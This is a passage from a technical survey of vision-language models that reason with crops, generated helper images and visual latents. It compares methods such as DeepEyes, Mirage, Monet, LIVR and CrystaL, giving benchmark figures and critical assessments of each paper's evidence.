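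### Telling a right crop from a wrong one

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested whether models describe their crops correctly. They replaced the model's first crop on V* with either a crop centred on the target object or a random crop without it, then checked whether the model's next text claimed to see the object.

| Model | Denied seeing an object that was there (%) | Claimed to see an object that wasn't (%) |
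|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 |
| FaithTwI (their model) | 8.7 | 2.2 |

DeepEyes nearly always wrote that the object was present and CodeV nearly always wrote that it was absent, so their text depended very little on the crop. CodeV's result is striking because its training was meant to make it faithful. In one example, it zoomed in on the correct area, wrote that the target was not there, zoomed again and eventually answered correctly.

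The test measures what the model writes about the picture, not what drives its answer. A model could write that it sees no glove and still be influenced by the pixels. For DeepEyes, though, neither the text nor the answer probabilities change much with the crop.

Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to see how this developed. During training, the model's accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent, while its rate of claiming to see the object in crops that lacked it rose from 51.7 to 100 percent. They infer that training contained too many questions the model could answer without zooming. Reading the crop earns no extra reward on such questions, and their number grows as the model improves.

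To fix this, they choose training questions according to the model's current ability. They generated 13,000 questions about small objects with known locations. During training, they measure the model's accuracy with the whole photo alone and with the correct crop added, and keep a question only if the crop raises accuracy by more than a set margin. Another reward encourages the model to answer without the tool when it reliably can.

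The resulting model, FaithTwI, does use its cropping tool, scoring 77.3 percent on the 8K images of HR-Bench with cropping and 71.5 percent without. The evidence that question selection made its descriptions faithful is weaker. With both the selection and the extra reward removed, the model still judged 91.9 percent of crops correctly, against 94.5 percent for the full method. Without a short initial phase of training on 1,000 worked examples, it judged only 51.9 percent correctly. Some of these examples show a model recovering after its first crop misses the target, and this seems to have mattered much more for judging crops than choosing the questions did. The selection had a clearer benefit for accuracy on the 8K images, which fell to 71.9 percent when Zhao and colleagues removed both parts.

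### Taking the images out

If a model doesn't use its added images, removing them should barely reduce its performance. Yang, Zhu and Huang (2026), in *Position: Your VLM May Not Be Thinking with Interleaved Images*, argue that this is true of current models. They credit the gains of cropping models mainly to better text generation after reinforcement learning.

In *Thinking Once Is Enough*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduce results for DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and Thyme on eight benchmarks. Without the images the models add, 11 of the 24 scores fell, seven rose and six didn't change. The largest fall was 1.5 points and the largest rise was 0.6. DeepEyes scored 84.3 percent on V* with and without its crops.

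This result may not hold for other models. Wang and colleagues found that these same three models lost little accuracy on V* when every crop was random, whereas Mini-o3 and both versions of Qwen3-VL lost a great deal. Thyme is a particularly weak test because it averaged only 0.1 tool calls per question in their V* runs, so there are few added images to remove. Mao and colleagues themselves caution against concluding that added images are never useful.

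Images may also matter during training even if the finished model can do without them. The developers of DeepEyes trained a version with text-only reasoning, and Mao and colleagues reproduce its scores. It scored close to the full model on V* (88.5 against 90.1 percent) and on 4K images (75.4 against 75.1), but much lower on 8K images (60.8 against 72.6). In tests by Yang, Zhu and Huang, however, DeepEyes scored no lower on 8K images without its crops. Training with crops may have taught the model to find more in the full photo, but this is only a guess because the two sets of scores come from different evaluations.

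### Do generated images do better?

A generated image could affect the answer more than a crop could, since it can show a view that isn't in the input. The most favourable evidence comes from *ThinkMorph-SSL* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which follows up on ThinkMorph, the version of Bagel that learned to draw mazes and jigsaws. *ThinkMorph-SSL* trained Bagel in two stages. Bagel first practised on about 271,000 damaged or altered images, with no question or instruction. It described each one, generated the restored version and described the result. It then learned from about 180,000 question-and-answer chains that contain helper images, such as a panorama assembled from several photos of a room.

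To see whether the images mattered, Gu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 150 spatial problems from the training set and 150 from MMSI, a benchmark of spatial questions. The model chose for itself whether to generate an image. On problems where it did so in some attempts but not in others, they compared the two kinds:

| Problems | Correct with images (%) | Correct without images (%) | Difference (points) |
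|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 69.4 | 32.2 | 37.2 |
| MMSI | 31.3 | 18.5 | 12.8 |

Comparing attempts at the same problem rules out the explanation that the model simply draws more often when problems are easier. But the comparison still shows only a correlation, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, because the model decides when to draw. Suppose that in one attempt it works out in text which way the camera turned and then draws the panorama, while in another it gets confused and never draws. The first attempt is more likely to be right even if the panorama contributes nothing.

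The worked chains used in training all contain images, so an attempt without one departs from what the model learned and may be a sign that something went wrong. The model scored 18.5 percent on MMSI when it made no images, far below the 31.6 percent that Bagel without this training gets on the whole benchmark by answering directly. The two figures cover different sets of questions, but the gap suggests that the attempts without images were unusually bad. In the original ThinkMorph work, however, attempts without images did better in a similar comparison on MMVP.

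A stronger test would keep the reasoning chain fixed up to the point where the model starts drawing, then continue it with and without the picture. Gao and colleagues did this for the maths model MathCanvas and found that the average benefit of the picture was close to zero. Another test would replace the picture with a panorama of a different room.

Gu and colleagues did control the image in a test of Bagel before training. On 500 spatial questions, it scored 47.4 percent when reasoning in text and 41.2 percent when forced to draw first. Replacing its drawing with a correct image raised the score only to 42.0 percent. The untrained model evidently couldn't use the correct image, which is consistent with how open models failed when given correct grids.

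A judge model marked serious defects in the drawings without seeing the final answer. On MMSI, 67.8 percent of the chains with a defective image ended in a wrong answer, compared with 47.4 percent of the others. In one case, the model's panorama left out a desk and some monitors and repeated a sofa, and the model gave the wrong direction. We'd expect this if the model relied on its drawings. But harder scenes would also produce more bad drawings and more wrong answers, so the figures don't show whether the model relied on them.

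### Losses between text and image

A generated helper image can fail to help because the model draws something other than what its text planned, or because it misreads what it drew. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking*, give an example in which a model plans a route through a maze, draws a path that departs from the plan and crosses walls, and then writes that the path reaches the goal without hitting any walls. They call this modal isolation, since text and images alternate without informing each other.

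They measure it by comparing three versions of the scene at each step: the one requested in the text, the one shown in the picture, and the one described in the next passage of text.

- drawing loss = distance between the requested scene and the drawn scene
- reading loss = distance between the drawn scene and the described scene

The total loss is a weighted sum of both over all steps in the chain. In practice, a vision-language model estimates the distances by following a scoring guide.

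Li and colleagues argue that the losses compound, because a bad drawing is harder to read correctly and a bad reading leads to a bad instruction for the next drawing. This holds only if the text depends on the picture to some extent. A model that ignores a faulty drawing and follows its own correct plan has a high reading loss but may still solve the maze. Reducing the loss should therefore make the chain more coherent, but may not always make the answer more accurate.

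Their training method, MoTiF, targets each loss separately. For reading, they replace one picture in each correct chain with a corrupted version. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then writes text that points out the error and either continues without the picture or asks for a new one. They then train Bagel on these repaired chains. For drawing, they use reinforcement learning to reward pictures that match the text's instruction. Neither the reward nor the filtering depends on whether the final answer is right, so a correct answer after a bad drawing is not rewarded. However, the original chains come from a program that solves the puzzles, so the model still sees many correct solutions.

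A separate model was trained for each of four puzzles: Sokoban, mazes, rearranging objects in a scene, and predicting where a bouncing ball ends up. Average accuracy rose from 25.4 percent for untuned Bagel to 67.2 percent after the training on corrupted pictures and 71.0 percent after the drawing rewards. Much of the gain could come from practice, since each tuned model trained on thousands of solved examples and untuned Bagel had no practice on these puzzles. The drawing rewards added 3.8 points, with the largest increase on Sokoban, from 43.7 to 50.0 percent.

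On the same tests, ThinkMorph averaged 36.1 percent with its pictures and 31.7 percent without them. The pictures helped most on the bouncing ball puzzle, raising accuracy from 37.3 to 48.0 percent, but hurt on Sokoban, lowering it from 22.2 to 18.3 percent. Li and colleagues chose the ball puzzle as the one that depends most on generating images and Sokoban as the one that depends most on reasoning.

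## How does a model produce visual latents?

A model that uses visual latents never produces pixels, so it avoids the mistakes it could make in drawing a helper image or reading it afterward. Even an ordinary vision-language model, which has no image generator, can produce visual latents after special training. The methods differ mainly in what they train the latents to match.

### Decoding step by step

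Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaved Latent Visual Reasoning with Selective Perceptual Modeling*, describe how their model, ILVR, switches between words and latents:

1. The model picks words as usual until it picks a special token, the opening marker.
2. The last layer's hidden state at the marker's position becomes the next input, as in Mirage.
3. The model processes the new position and produces another hidden state, which becomes the following input. This continues until there are eight latents.
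4. A closing marker ends the run.
5. The model returns to picking words.

The model can open another run after more text, so one chain may contain several.

Developers usually fix the number of latents in advance. Mirage uses four, and most other models use between four and 16. A model ends a text by picking an end token, but it doesn't pick tokens during a latent run, so it needs another signal to stop. Li and colleagues tried two such signals for their model LVR in *Latent Visual Reasoning*, but a fixed number of latents worked best. The first signal was a trainable vector that ended the run when a hidden state came close to it. The distances were unreliable, the model often continued to the limit, and accuracy on V* fell from 81.7 to 39.8 percent. They also trained the model to predict the closing marker at the right moment, but it learned to produce no latents.

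### The training objective

Pretraining shapes the last hidden state to score the next word. It gives the model no practice at using that vector as an input, so the model has to learn this from examples. Each example is a chain of reasoning with a helper image where the latents should go. The developers convert the helper image into oracle latents, the target vectors, and train the model on words and latents together:

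- total loss = text loss + λ × average of (1 − cos(h, z)) over the latents
- cos(h, z) = (h · z) ÷ (length of h × length of z)

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The hidden state that will serve as a latent is h, its oracle latent is z, and λ sets the weight of the alignment loss. The text loss is the usual one for language models, the negative log of the probability the model gives the correct next word. If that probability is 0.5, the loss for that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

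Real latents have several thousand entries, but this example uses two. Let the hidden state be h = (3, 4) and the target be z = (4, 3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and both vectors have length 5. The cosine is therefore 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, and the loss is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. A hidden state at a right angle to the target, such as (−3, 4), has a loss of 1, and one pointing the opposite way has a loss of 2.

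The cosine depends only on direction, so doubling h from (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the loss at 0.04. LVR instead uses squared error, which also depends on length, so the same doubling raises the loss from 1 + 1 = 2 to 4 + 25 = 29.

Latents can have a low alignment loss even if they don't differ from one picture to another. Suppose the target is (4, 3) for one maze and (3, 4) for a second. A model that always produces (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.99 with both targets and a loss of 0.01, but its latents carry no information about which maze it was given. The more alike the targets are, the lower the loss a constant output can reach.

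Results can also be sensitive to the weight λ. Dong and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10, and average accuracy on three benchmarks unlike the training data was 31.8, 33.3, 34.8, 31.6 and 33.6 percent, respectively. Since accuracy doesn't rise and fall smoothly with the weight, much of the variation is probably noise, and gaps of a point or two between versions of the model may also be noise.

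### Teacher forcing

While a model trains on oracle latents, it learns to predict each one from a sequence that contains the oracle versions of the earlier latents instead of its own predictions. This is called teacher forcing, and language models learn text in the same way. It is fast because the whole chain is known in advance, so the model can process every position in one pass.

At inference, the model has no helper image and so no oracle latents. Its own first latent will be slightly off target, so the next step starts from an input unlike those in training. In the small example, the model would have learned to continue from (4, 3) but would have to continue from (3, 4).

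This mismatch affects text less because a hidden state that is slightly off usually still selects the right word, and the model then looks up that word's exact vector. A latent step has no such correction, so errors can grow from one latent to the next.

Mirage's accuracy on questions about where a series of moves in a maze ends was 86, 87 and 88 percent with 2, 4 and 6 latents, but only 75 percent with 8. Yang and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors explain the drop. Longer runs don't always reduce accuracy, since LVR's accuracy on V* was about the same with 4, 8 and 16 latents (81.2, 81.7 and 80.6 percent).

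The usual remedy is a further training stage in which the model feeds back its own hidden states. The text loss can still improve the latents, because each latent passes into the next step unchanged and gradients from later words can flow back through it. Gradients can't flow back through a generated word in the same way, because the model chooses it from a list. This stage is slower because the model has to produce the latents one after another. For one of Mirage's maze tasks, training on a single GPU took about 3.5 hours with oracle latents and 7.2 hours with the model's own.

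### Mirage from start to finish

Yang and colleagues built Mirage on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and trained it in both stages, then with reinforcement learning. Later methods mostly change one part of this procedure.

Yang and colleagues first made helper images for about 1,000 training problems per task. For maze planning, they drew the solution on the map with red arrows. For jigsaws, they pasted a randomly chosen candidate into the gap. For questions about what a person would see after turning or moving, a video generator rendered the new view, and a vision-language model picked the most informative of nine frames. The chosen frame may not match the real scene.

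A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, wrote the text around each image. For the mazes, it received the correct route and instructions to justify that route as if it had worked it out. In the maze example that Yang and colleagues print, the text goes through all four moves before the helper image appears, and the answer then repeats the moves. Latents in that position could do little more than confirm a route the text had already given.

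The next step was to compress each helper image into four target vectors by averaging its image tokens. A 448 by 448 pixel image gives 256 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, so each target would be the average of 64 tokens. If a red arrow crosses only a few of the 64 patches they cover, the average mixes it with a lot of background.

In the alignment stage, the model was trained with teacher forcing to write the text and match the four targets. The paper is inconsistent about how it weighted these two goals. Its formula multiplies the text loss by 0.1, which favors matching the picture, while its appendix multiplies the alignment loss by 0.1, which favors the text.

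In the free-running stage, the model produced its own latents. Yang and colleagues dropped the alignment loss and kept only the text loss, so the latents no longer had to resemble a picture.

The last step was reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard method for training models to reason. The model produced five answers to each problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and correct formatting earned 0.1. Training made the words in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely.

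These are the percentages of 400 test mazes from VSP for which each version planned a correct route:

| Training | Answers directly | Writes its reasoning first | Writes its reasoning, plus GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without latents | 72 | 47 | 51 |
| With latents | 76 | 58 | 60 |

Qwen2.5-VL scored 6 percent before any of this training. Latents raised accuracy in every column, but the best model wrote no reasoning. Without latents, the model trained to write out its reasoning scored 25 points lower than the one trained to answer directly. Yang and colleagues suspect that the 32B model's explanations were flawed, and that written reasoning may not help on tasks that rely heavily on perception. So the 11-point gain in the middle column may partly come from latents limiting the harm from poor explanations. The gain over the strongest model without latents is 4 points, or about 16 mazes.

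Yang and colleagues also tested what each stage contributed, using the version that writes its reasoning. It scored 58 percent with both supervised stages. With only the free-running stage it scored 52 percent, 5 points above the text-only version, even though its latents had never had a visual target. With only the alignment stage it scored 21 percent, far below the text-only version.

They attribute the poor result after alignment alone to over-constraining the model by matching image features. Teacher forcing could also explain it, because a model that has only continued from oracle latents must then continue from its own. The free-running stage removes both the alignment loss and this mismatch, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

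Fine-tuned models solved nearly all the mazes when given the real helper image as input. Yang and colleagues treat this as the upper limit for latents that capture everything in the image. But the helper image has the solution drawn on it, so its latents would contain the answer as well as help the model reach it. A model that could produce them accurately would already have found the route.

### Copying a region of the photo

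LVR trains on VisCoT's 438,000 questions. Its targets are the photo's image tokens inside the box that marks the relevant region, so it needs no helper images. LanteRn's latents also represent a region of the photo.

During training, LVR uses as many latents as there are tokens in the boxed region. A region of 280 by 140 pixels covers 10 × 5 = 50 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, but at inference the model produces only 4, 8 or 16 latents. If it produces them in the order it learned, eight latents would cover most of the region's top row and nothing below it. Accuracy on V* hardly changed with the number of latents, which is hard to explain if the latents work as a copy of the region.

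LVR still scored higher than a model that Li and colleagues tuned on the same questions without latents. With eight latents, LVR scored 81.7 percent on V* and the other model scored 79.1 percent, a difference of five questions. On MMVP, the scores were 71.7 and 65.7 percent.

### Choosing the relevant features

Dong and colleagues designed ILVR to fix two weaknesses they saw in Mirage. Averaging a whole picture discards detail, and a single run of latents can't follow a situation that changes during the reasoning, as when a chess problem may require checking several moves in turn. ILVR's training chains therefore alternate text with several helper images, and each image becomes its own run of eight latents.

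The targets come from a second copy of the model, called a momentum teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of those of the model being trained. For each helper image, the teacher combines its vectors for the question, the input picture and the reasoning so far into one query vector. It then selects the eight features of the helper image with the highest cosine similarity to the query. The same image can therefore give different targets at different points in the reasoning. A free-running stage like Mirage's follows this alignment stage.

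ILVR scored 81.5 percent on the VSP mazes, against 76.0 for Mirage. On the three benchmarks unlike the training data, the average scores were closer together: 37.5 percent for ILVR, 34.3 for Mirage, 33.6 for a model that learned to reason in text, and 32.8 for Qwen2.5-VL without tuning.

To see which change helped, Dong and colleagues measured accuracy after the alignment stage alone. Selecting features instead of averaging them raised accuracy from 31.5 to 32.4 percent, and using several runs raised it to 34.8 percent. Changing the loss weight shifted accuracy by more than selection did, so the evidence for selection is weak. The evidence for using several runs is somewhat stronger.

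### Learning targets from text

In *Monet*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that latents should help the model describe what the helper image shows, rather than match image features. They also worry that a model can memorise the text that follows the latents without learning anything useful from the images.

The data consists of about 125,000 examples from existing collections of chains with helper images. Each example has a question that Qwen2.5-VL 7B got wrong from the original picture and the 72B version got right from the helper images alone. Other language models then marked the words in each chain that depend on looking at a helper image, such as the name of an object in a crop. Almost 119,000 of the examples came from VisCoT, so most of the helper images are crops or photos with boxes drawn on them.

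Supervised training had three stages. In the warm-up stage, the model learned from reasoning chains that included real helper images. Before the warm-up, these images barely improved its predictions of the marked words, but they helped more as training went on.

The next stage used two copies of the warmed-up model, a teacher and a student. The teacher processed the chain with the helper images. The student produced latents, and only those latents could draw on the helper images, so any information about the images had to pass through the latents to reach the text that followed. The student learned to match the teacher's hidden states at the marked words.

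Wang and colleagues also allowed this matching loss to change the model only through the latents. Without this restriction, accuracy on V* fell from 82.2 to 46.1 percent. They believe the model otherwise reduces the loss without improving its latents.

The student can't be the final model because its latents depend on helper images that aren't available in normal use. In the last supervised stage, a fresh copy of the warmed-up model therefore learned to produce the student's latents from the question and the original photo. It had to match them at every layer, whereas Mirage and LVR match only the last layer.

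After reinforcement learning, Monet scored 83.3 percent on V*, compared with 76.4 for the original Qwen2.5-VL and 81.7 for the same model tuned on the 125,000 chains without latents. The gap between the two tuned models is only three questions on V*, but it is wider on the 8K images of HR-Bench, where Monet scored 68.0 percent and the model tuned without latents scored 61.6. The comparison slightly favours Monet because Wang and colleagues tried 8, 10, 12 and 16 latents at test time and reported the best result.

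### Reinforcement learning on latents

GRPO compares each sampled word's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that produced it. A latent has no such probability because the model doesn't choose it from a list. GRPO can therefore raise or lower the probability of words but can't directly reward a latent.

Li and colleagues worked around this for LVR by recording the latents in each sampled answer and replaying them when they calculated the probabilities of the words. They also gave as much reward for using the latent markers as for a correct answer. Without the marker reward, the model went back to answering only in text. On a 3-billion-parameter version with eight latents, the method raised V* accuracy from 65.5 to 67.0 percent, a gain of three questions.

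Wang and colleagues found that GRPO raised Monet's accuracy on three benchmarks and lowered it on two, including a drop from 82.2 to 80.1 percent on V*. When they varied the number of latents at test time, the GRPO version matched or beat the version without GRPO with no latents, but did worse with most other numbers of latents. They conclude that GRPO mainly improved the model's reasoning in text.

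Their alternative, VLPO (visual-latent policy optimization), gives each latent an approximate probability. It treats the latent from the sampled answer as a random draw centred on the latent that the updated model would produce in the same place:

- ratio for a word = probability under the updated model ÷ probability under the old model
- ratio for a latent = exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²), where d is the distance between the old latent and the new one

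The ratio is 1 if the two latents are identical and shrinks as they move apart. Monet uses σ = 10, so a squared distance of 20 gives a ratio of exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. If an answer was better than average, training increases the ratio, which moves the new latent towards the old one.

VLPO raised accuracy on all five benchmarks by 1.1 to 4.5 points, but its formula is better suited to preserving good latents than to finding better ones. If an update starts from the same model that produced the answers, the old and new latents are the same, so the formula gives no direction for improvement. It has an effect only after other changes have moved the latents, and then it pulls the latents from successful answers back to where they were.

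LVR rewards the model for using latents, but Wang and colleagues chose not to because they expected that such a reward would make the model use them indiscriminately.

### Targets from specialist vision models

*Sketch-in-Latents* (Tong, Gu and colleagues, 2025) takes its training targets from SigLIP2, a separate image encoder used only during training, rather than from the model's own image processing. It averages SigLIP2's features for each helper image into 27 vectors and trains its model, SkiLa, to match them using squared error. SkiLa can produce several runs of latents in one reasoning chain. It ends each run by generating a closing marker, with a cap of 54 latents, twice the number used in training.

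The model scored 81.5 percent on V* when trained with targets from Qwen's own encoder and 84.3 percent with targets from SigLIP2. Untuned Qwen2.5-VL scored 78.5 percent, and a version tuned on the same data without latents scored 69.1 percent. As with Mirage, much of the advantage over the text-only version comes from avoiding the drop in accuracy that text-only tuning caused.

Qin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Visual-Thought*, use four specialist models and no helper images. Their model, CoVT, produces 20 visual tokens in its chain of thought:

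- eight for segmentation, each of which must prompt a segmentation model to outline one object
- four for depth, which must reconstruct a map of how far away each part of the scene is
- four for edges, which must reconstruct the outlines in the picture
- four for the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder

The total loss adds the errors on these four tasks to the usual text loss. Small decoders can turn the tokens back into masks and maps that a person can inspect, which is impossible with Mirage's averages. Qin and colleagues report a gain of 5.5 percent on CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual perception, and 14.0 percent on its depth questions. A readable depth map is good evidence that the tokens encode depth, but not that the model uses the tokens.

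### Mixing in real image tokens

In *Reasoning in the Dark*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) present IVT-LR, a model that takes as input, at each latent step, its last hidden state and the few original image tokens it attends to most. The method needs no visual targets because it copies the visual content from the input. Training starts with written reasoning and replaces one written step at a time with a latent step, using only the text loss.

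IVT-LR is built on Qwen2-VL, the predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL. It scored 71.8 percent on M³CoT, a benchmark of multi-step questions about images. The best of the six other methods tested scored 64.3 percent and took about four times as long per question.

Removing the image tokens from the latent steps lowered the score to 46.6 percent, and removing the hidden states lowered it to 52.2 percent. Removing both gave 58.0 percent, higher than removing either one alone. Part of the single-component drops may therefore come from an incomplete latent step disrupting the model, so they probably overstate what each component contributes.

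### Replacing a unified model's own pictures

All of the models above answer in text. *Oddin* (Ko, Kim and Kang, 2026) covers tasks where the answer is a picture, such as the final state of a sliding puzzle. It uses the unified model SenseNova-U1.5 to train a version of that model that skips the intermediate pictures.

The original model solves problems by alternating text and generated images. Ko and colleagues keep the 17,051 resulting chains whose final image passes an automatic check. They replace each intermediate picture with a block of four latents and leave the text and the final image unchanged. The new version, Oddin, learns to reproduce the final image and to match the probabilities that the original model gives each word when it has the intermediate pictures. No loss compares the latents with the pictures they replace.

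Mirage and ILVR feed hidden states back as inputs, whereas each of Oddin's latent blocks contains the same four learned vectors for every problem. A small set of extra weights is active only at those positions, where the model has to compute anything specific to the problem from the rest of the sequence.

Oddin solved 65 percent of 700 test problems, compared with 52 percent for the original model with its intermediate pictures and 39 percent with text reasoning alone. It also generated 84 percent fewer tokens, because a picture takes 1,026 tokens and a latent block takes six, including its markers. But Oddin did worse than the original model at connecting dots in order (49 against 63 percent), and Ko and colleagues say that its latents lack precise spatial information.

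Part of Oddin's gain may come from training on successful chains from the same seven tasks, which the original model did not receive. Comparing Oddin with a version tuned on the same chains with the pictures left in would show how much the latents themselves add.

In a test with 30 problems per task, Ko and colleagues also hid all the latent blocks from Oddin while it generated the final image. Accuracy fell in most tasks and came close to zero in three, so the final image depends on those blocks. But hiding a block removes the extra computation along with any visual content, and losing either could explain the drop.

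## Can visual latents emerge without visual targets?

Mirage, LVR and Monet learn to produce latents by matching them to vectors from a helper image or a region of the photo. Other methods give the model no such targets, and some of their developers say visual content emerges in the latents by itself.

Whether visual content in a model's latents counts as emergent depends on what the training rewards. In the strict sense, it is emergent if the model trains only on the answer and still learns to store that content. In a looser sense, it is emergent if the developers never specify the content but block or damage the model's view of the image, so that it can answer well only by storing something useful. Content copied from supplied targets isn't emergent. The unexpected zooms that ThinkMorph drew are a separate matter because they are visible pictures, not latents.

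### Hiding the image from the answer

*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) blocks the model's view of the image. Its method, LIVR, uses no visual targets, unlike the similarly named LVR. It adds 16 new tokens after the question. As in Oddin, the inputs at these positions are learned vectors that are the same for every question, so any content specific to a picture has to form in the hidden states there. Such tokens could easily become pause tokens, which carry no content and only give the model extra computing steps.

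To prevent this, LIVR first restricts which positions can draw on which:

- The latents can draw on the image and the question.
- The question can't draw on the image.
- The answer can draw on the question and the latents, but not on the image.

The loss covers only the answer. On the suits puzzle, the model could learn to choose the right piece only if the latents carried information about the lapels, or at least about which piece fits. After four passes through the training data, Li and colleagues lift the restrictions and train for six more passes, so that the model learns to use the latents alongside the image.

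With 1,000 training examples per task, LIVR had higher average accuracy than ordinary tuning across nine perception tasks. The average rose from 61.6 to 67.9 percent for Qwen2.5-VL 3B, from 74.1 to 77.6 for Qwen3-VL 4B, and from 63.7 to 69.3 for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B. Much of the LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 gain came from one task, matching points that serve the same function on two objects. Ordinary tuning scored 23.3 percent on that task, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and LIVR scored 50.7. The average gain on the other eight tasks was 2.9 points.

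LIVR also did about as well as Mirage on the VSP mazes (77.5 percent against 76.0), with the same number of latents and no helper images. Any gain Mirage makes on these mazes probably doesn't require the helper images.

The most informative controls use Qwen3-VL 4B on a task where the model picks the box that best fits a named object. Ordinary tuning without latents scored 79.51 percent. These are the scores for two models with latents:

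| Condition at test time | Latents, trained without restrictions (%) | LIVR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.51 | 83.61 |
| Latents removed | 79.51 | 76.23 |
| Image available only through the latents | 43.44 | 70.49 |

The model trained without restrictions had only extra positions and an answer loss. It scored the same as ordinary tuning, and removing its latents made no difference. When the image could reach the answer only through the latents, the model did no better than guessing between two boxes. Its latents evidently held nothing useful about the image, so visual content had not emerged in the strict sense.

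Under the restrictions, LIVR's latents carried enough information for the model to answer 70.49 percent of the questions without any other view of the image. Blocking only the answer's access to the image wasn't enough, because visual information leaked through the question. The finished model then scored 77.87 percent, less than ordinary tuning. *LUT* (2026) describes a later method with a similar restriction and gives a similar reason for it, that the answer alone provides little direct guidance for the latents.

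The gains in this test are small. The percentages fit a test of 122 questions, so LIVR answered five more correctly than ordinary tuning did. With eight or 32 latents instead of 16, it answered only one more correctly. Li and colleagues chose 16 after trying several numbers on this task and two others, so the reported score is somewhat inflated. The gain on matching functional points is more robust, since LIVR beat ordinary tuning there with every number of latents they tried.

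The drop after removing the latents is weak evidence that they hold visual content, because LIVR never trained without them and may perform worse just because they are missing. The test with the image hidden is better evidence, but it doesn't show what the latents hold. They come after the question, so they could encode only the conclusion that the first piece fits, which would give the same low loss as encoding the shape of the lapel. The test also doesn't show how much the answer depends on the latents when the image is available.

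### Blurring the image

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CrystaL*, damage the image instead of hiding it. Their subtitle refers to the "spontaneous emergence" of visual latents. In training, the model processes each example once with the intact image and once with a corrupted copy, usually a blurred one. At the eight latent positions, they replace the hidden states in every layer of the corrupted run with those from the intact run. If the question is about the name painted on the boat in the harbour photo, and the blur makes it unreadable, the corrupted run can get the name only from the copied latents.

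The loss adds four terms:

- total loss = text loss with the intact image + text loss with the corrupted image + answer mismatch + attention mismatch

The answer mismatch is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It sums p × ln(p ÷ q) over all possible words, where p is the intact run's probability for a word and q is the corrupted run's. It is zero when the two runs give the same probabilities. If the intact run gives the right name a probability of 0.9 and the corrupted run gives it 0.6, with one alternative taking the rest, the mismatch is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.23. The attention mismatch compares how strongly the answer attends to each latent in the two runs.

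Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B this way on 16,000 examples. CrystaL averaged 75.4 percent on eight benchmarks, against 71.1 for the untuned model and 74.0 for LIVR. On V*, it beat ordinary tuning by 4.2 points, or eight questions. On BLINK, it scored 55.9 percent, barely above the untuned model's 55.7.

Most of the improvement came without the two mismatch terms. The untuned model averaged 67.7 percent across six benchmarks. Training with the text loss on corrupted images and copied latents raised this to 71.0, and the full method reached 72.0. That last one-point gain is small for these experiments, where doubling the number of latents to 16 lowered the average to 69.6 and the score on CV-Bench's 3D questions from 84.4 to 72.6 percent.

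"Induced" would be a better word than "spontaneous" here. The developers don't specify which features the latents should hold, so any visual content is emergent in the looser sense. But to make the latents necessary, they blur the image, copy the latents across and penalise the answer for attending to them differently.

It is also uncertain how much visual content the latents contain. The main experiments measure accuracy and don't test the effect of replacing the finished model's latents. Training on blurred images might by itself make a model better at fine detail, and training with the blur but without the copied latents would test this. As with LIVR, the latents could also carry the answer instead of information about the picture.

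### What remains after the targets are gone

Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues, in *Modality-Agnostic Latent Thinking*, train Mull-Tokens first with targets and then without them. They begin with chains of reasoning that contain words and helper images, and insert a Mull-Token before each step. The hidden state at the token has to predict the next word or, if the next step is an image, match the image's encoded vector, with the same cosine loss that Mirage uses. In the next stage, they delete the written steps and helper images, put 20 Mull-Tokens after the question, and train on the answer alone. A last stage uses GRPO.

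They also trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL 7B that skipped the supervised first stage, or used only text in it. These are the percentages of correct answers before GRPO on BLINK's spatial tasks, VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos), SAT-Real (the effects of actions and movements) and ERQA (questions related to robotics):

| Training | BLINK | VSI-Bench | SAT-Real | ERQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
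| Answers only, no Mull-Tokens | 61.4 | 32.4 | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| Mull-Tokens, no first stage | 59.2 | 29.8 | 67.3 | 37.8 |
| Mull-Tokens, first stage with text | 65.9 | 32.0 | 71.3 | 38.5 |
| Mull-Tokens, first stage with text and images | 66.8 | 33.0 | 77.7 | 38.3 |

Without the first stage, the model did worse on all four benchmarks than one with no extra tokens. This agrees with the LIVR control. Mirage is a partial exception because its version without visual targets still beat the text-only version on mazes.

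The first stage helps, though not always mainly because of the images. On BLINK, text alone produced 4.5 of the 5.4 points gained over training on answers only. The images mattered more on SAT-Real, where they added 6.4 points.

It is unknown whether the tokens still hold visual content after the second stage. That stage no longer has a loss that keeps it there, and the first stage's benefit may come from what the rest of the model learned from the chains. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on answers could learn to ignore the tokens, but argue that GRPO prevents this by rewarding latents that cause correct answers. However, the reward depends only on the answer, so a model that ignores the tokens and answers correctly gets the same reward. GRPO raised the overall average only from 53.92 to 54.04 percent.

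### Do latents that respond to the image matter?

Developers often support the claim that latents are visual by showing that they respond to the image. For LIVR, Li and colleagues mapped where the latents attend. On a question about matching points on two motorcycles, the latents attended to the handle, and on a counting question they attended to the cows. Li and colleagues selected these examples, and some attention also went to irrelevant patches. The maps indicate which parts of the image a latent draws information from, but not what information it encodes.

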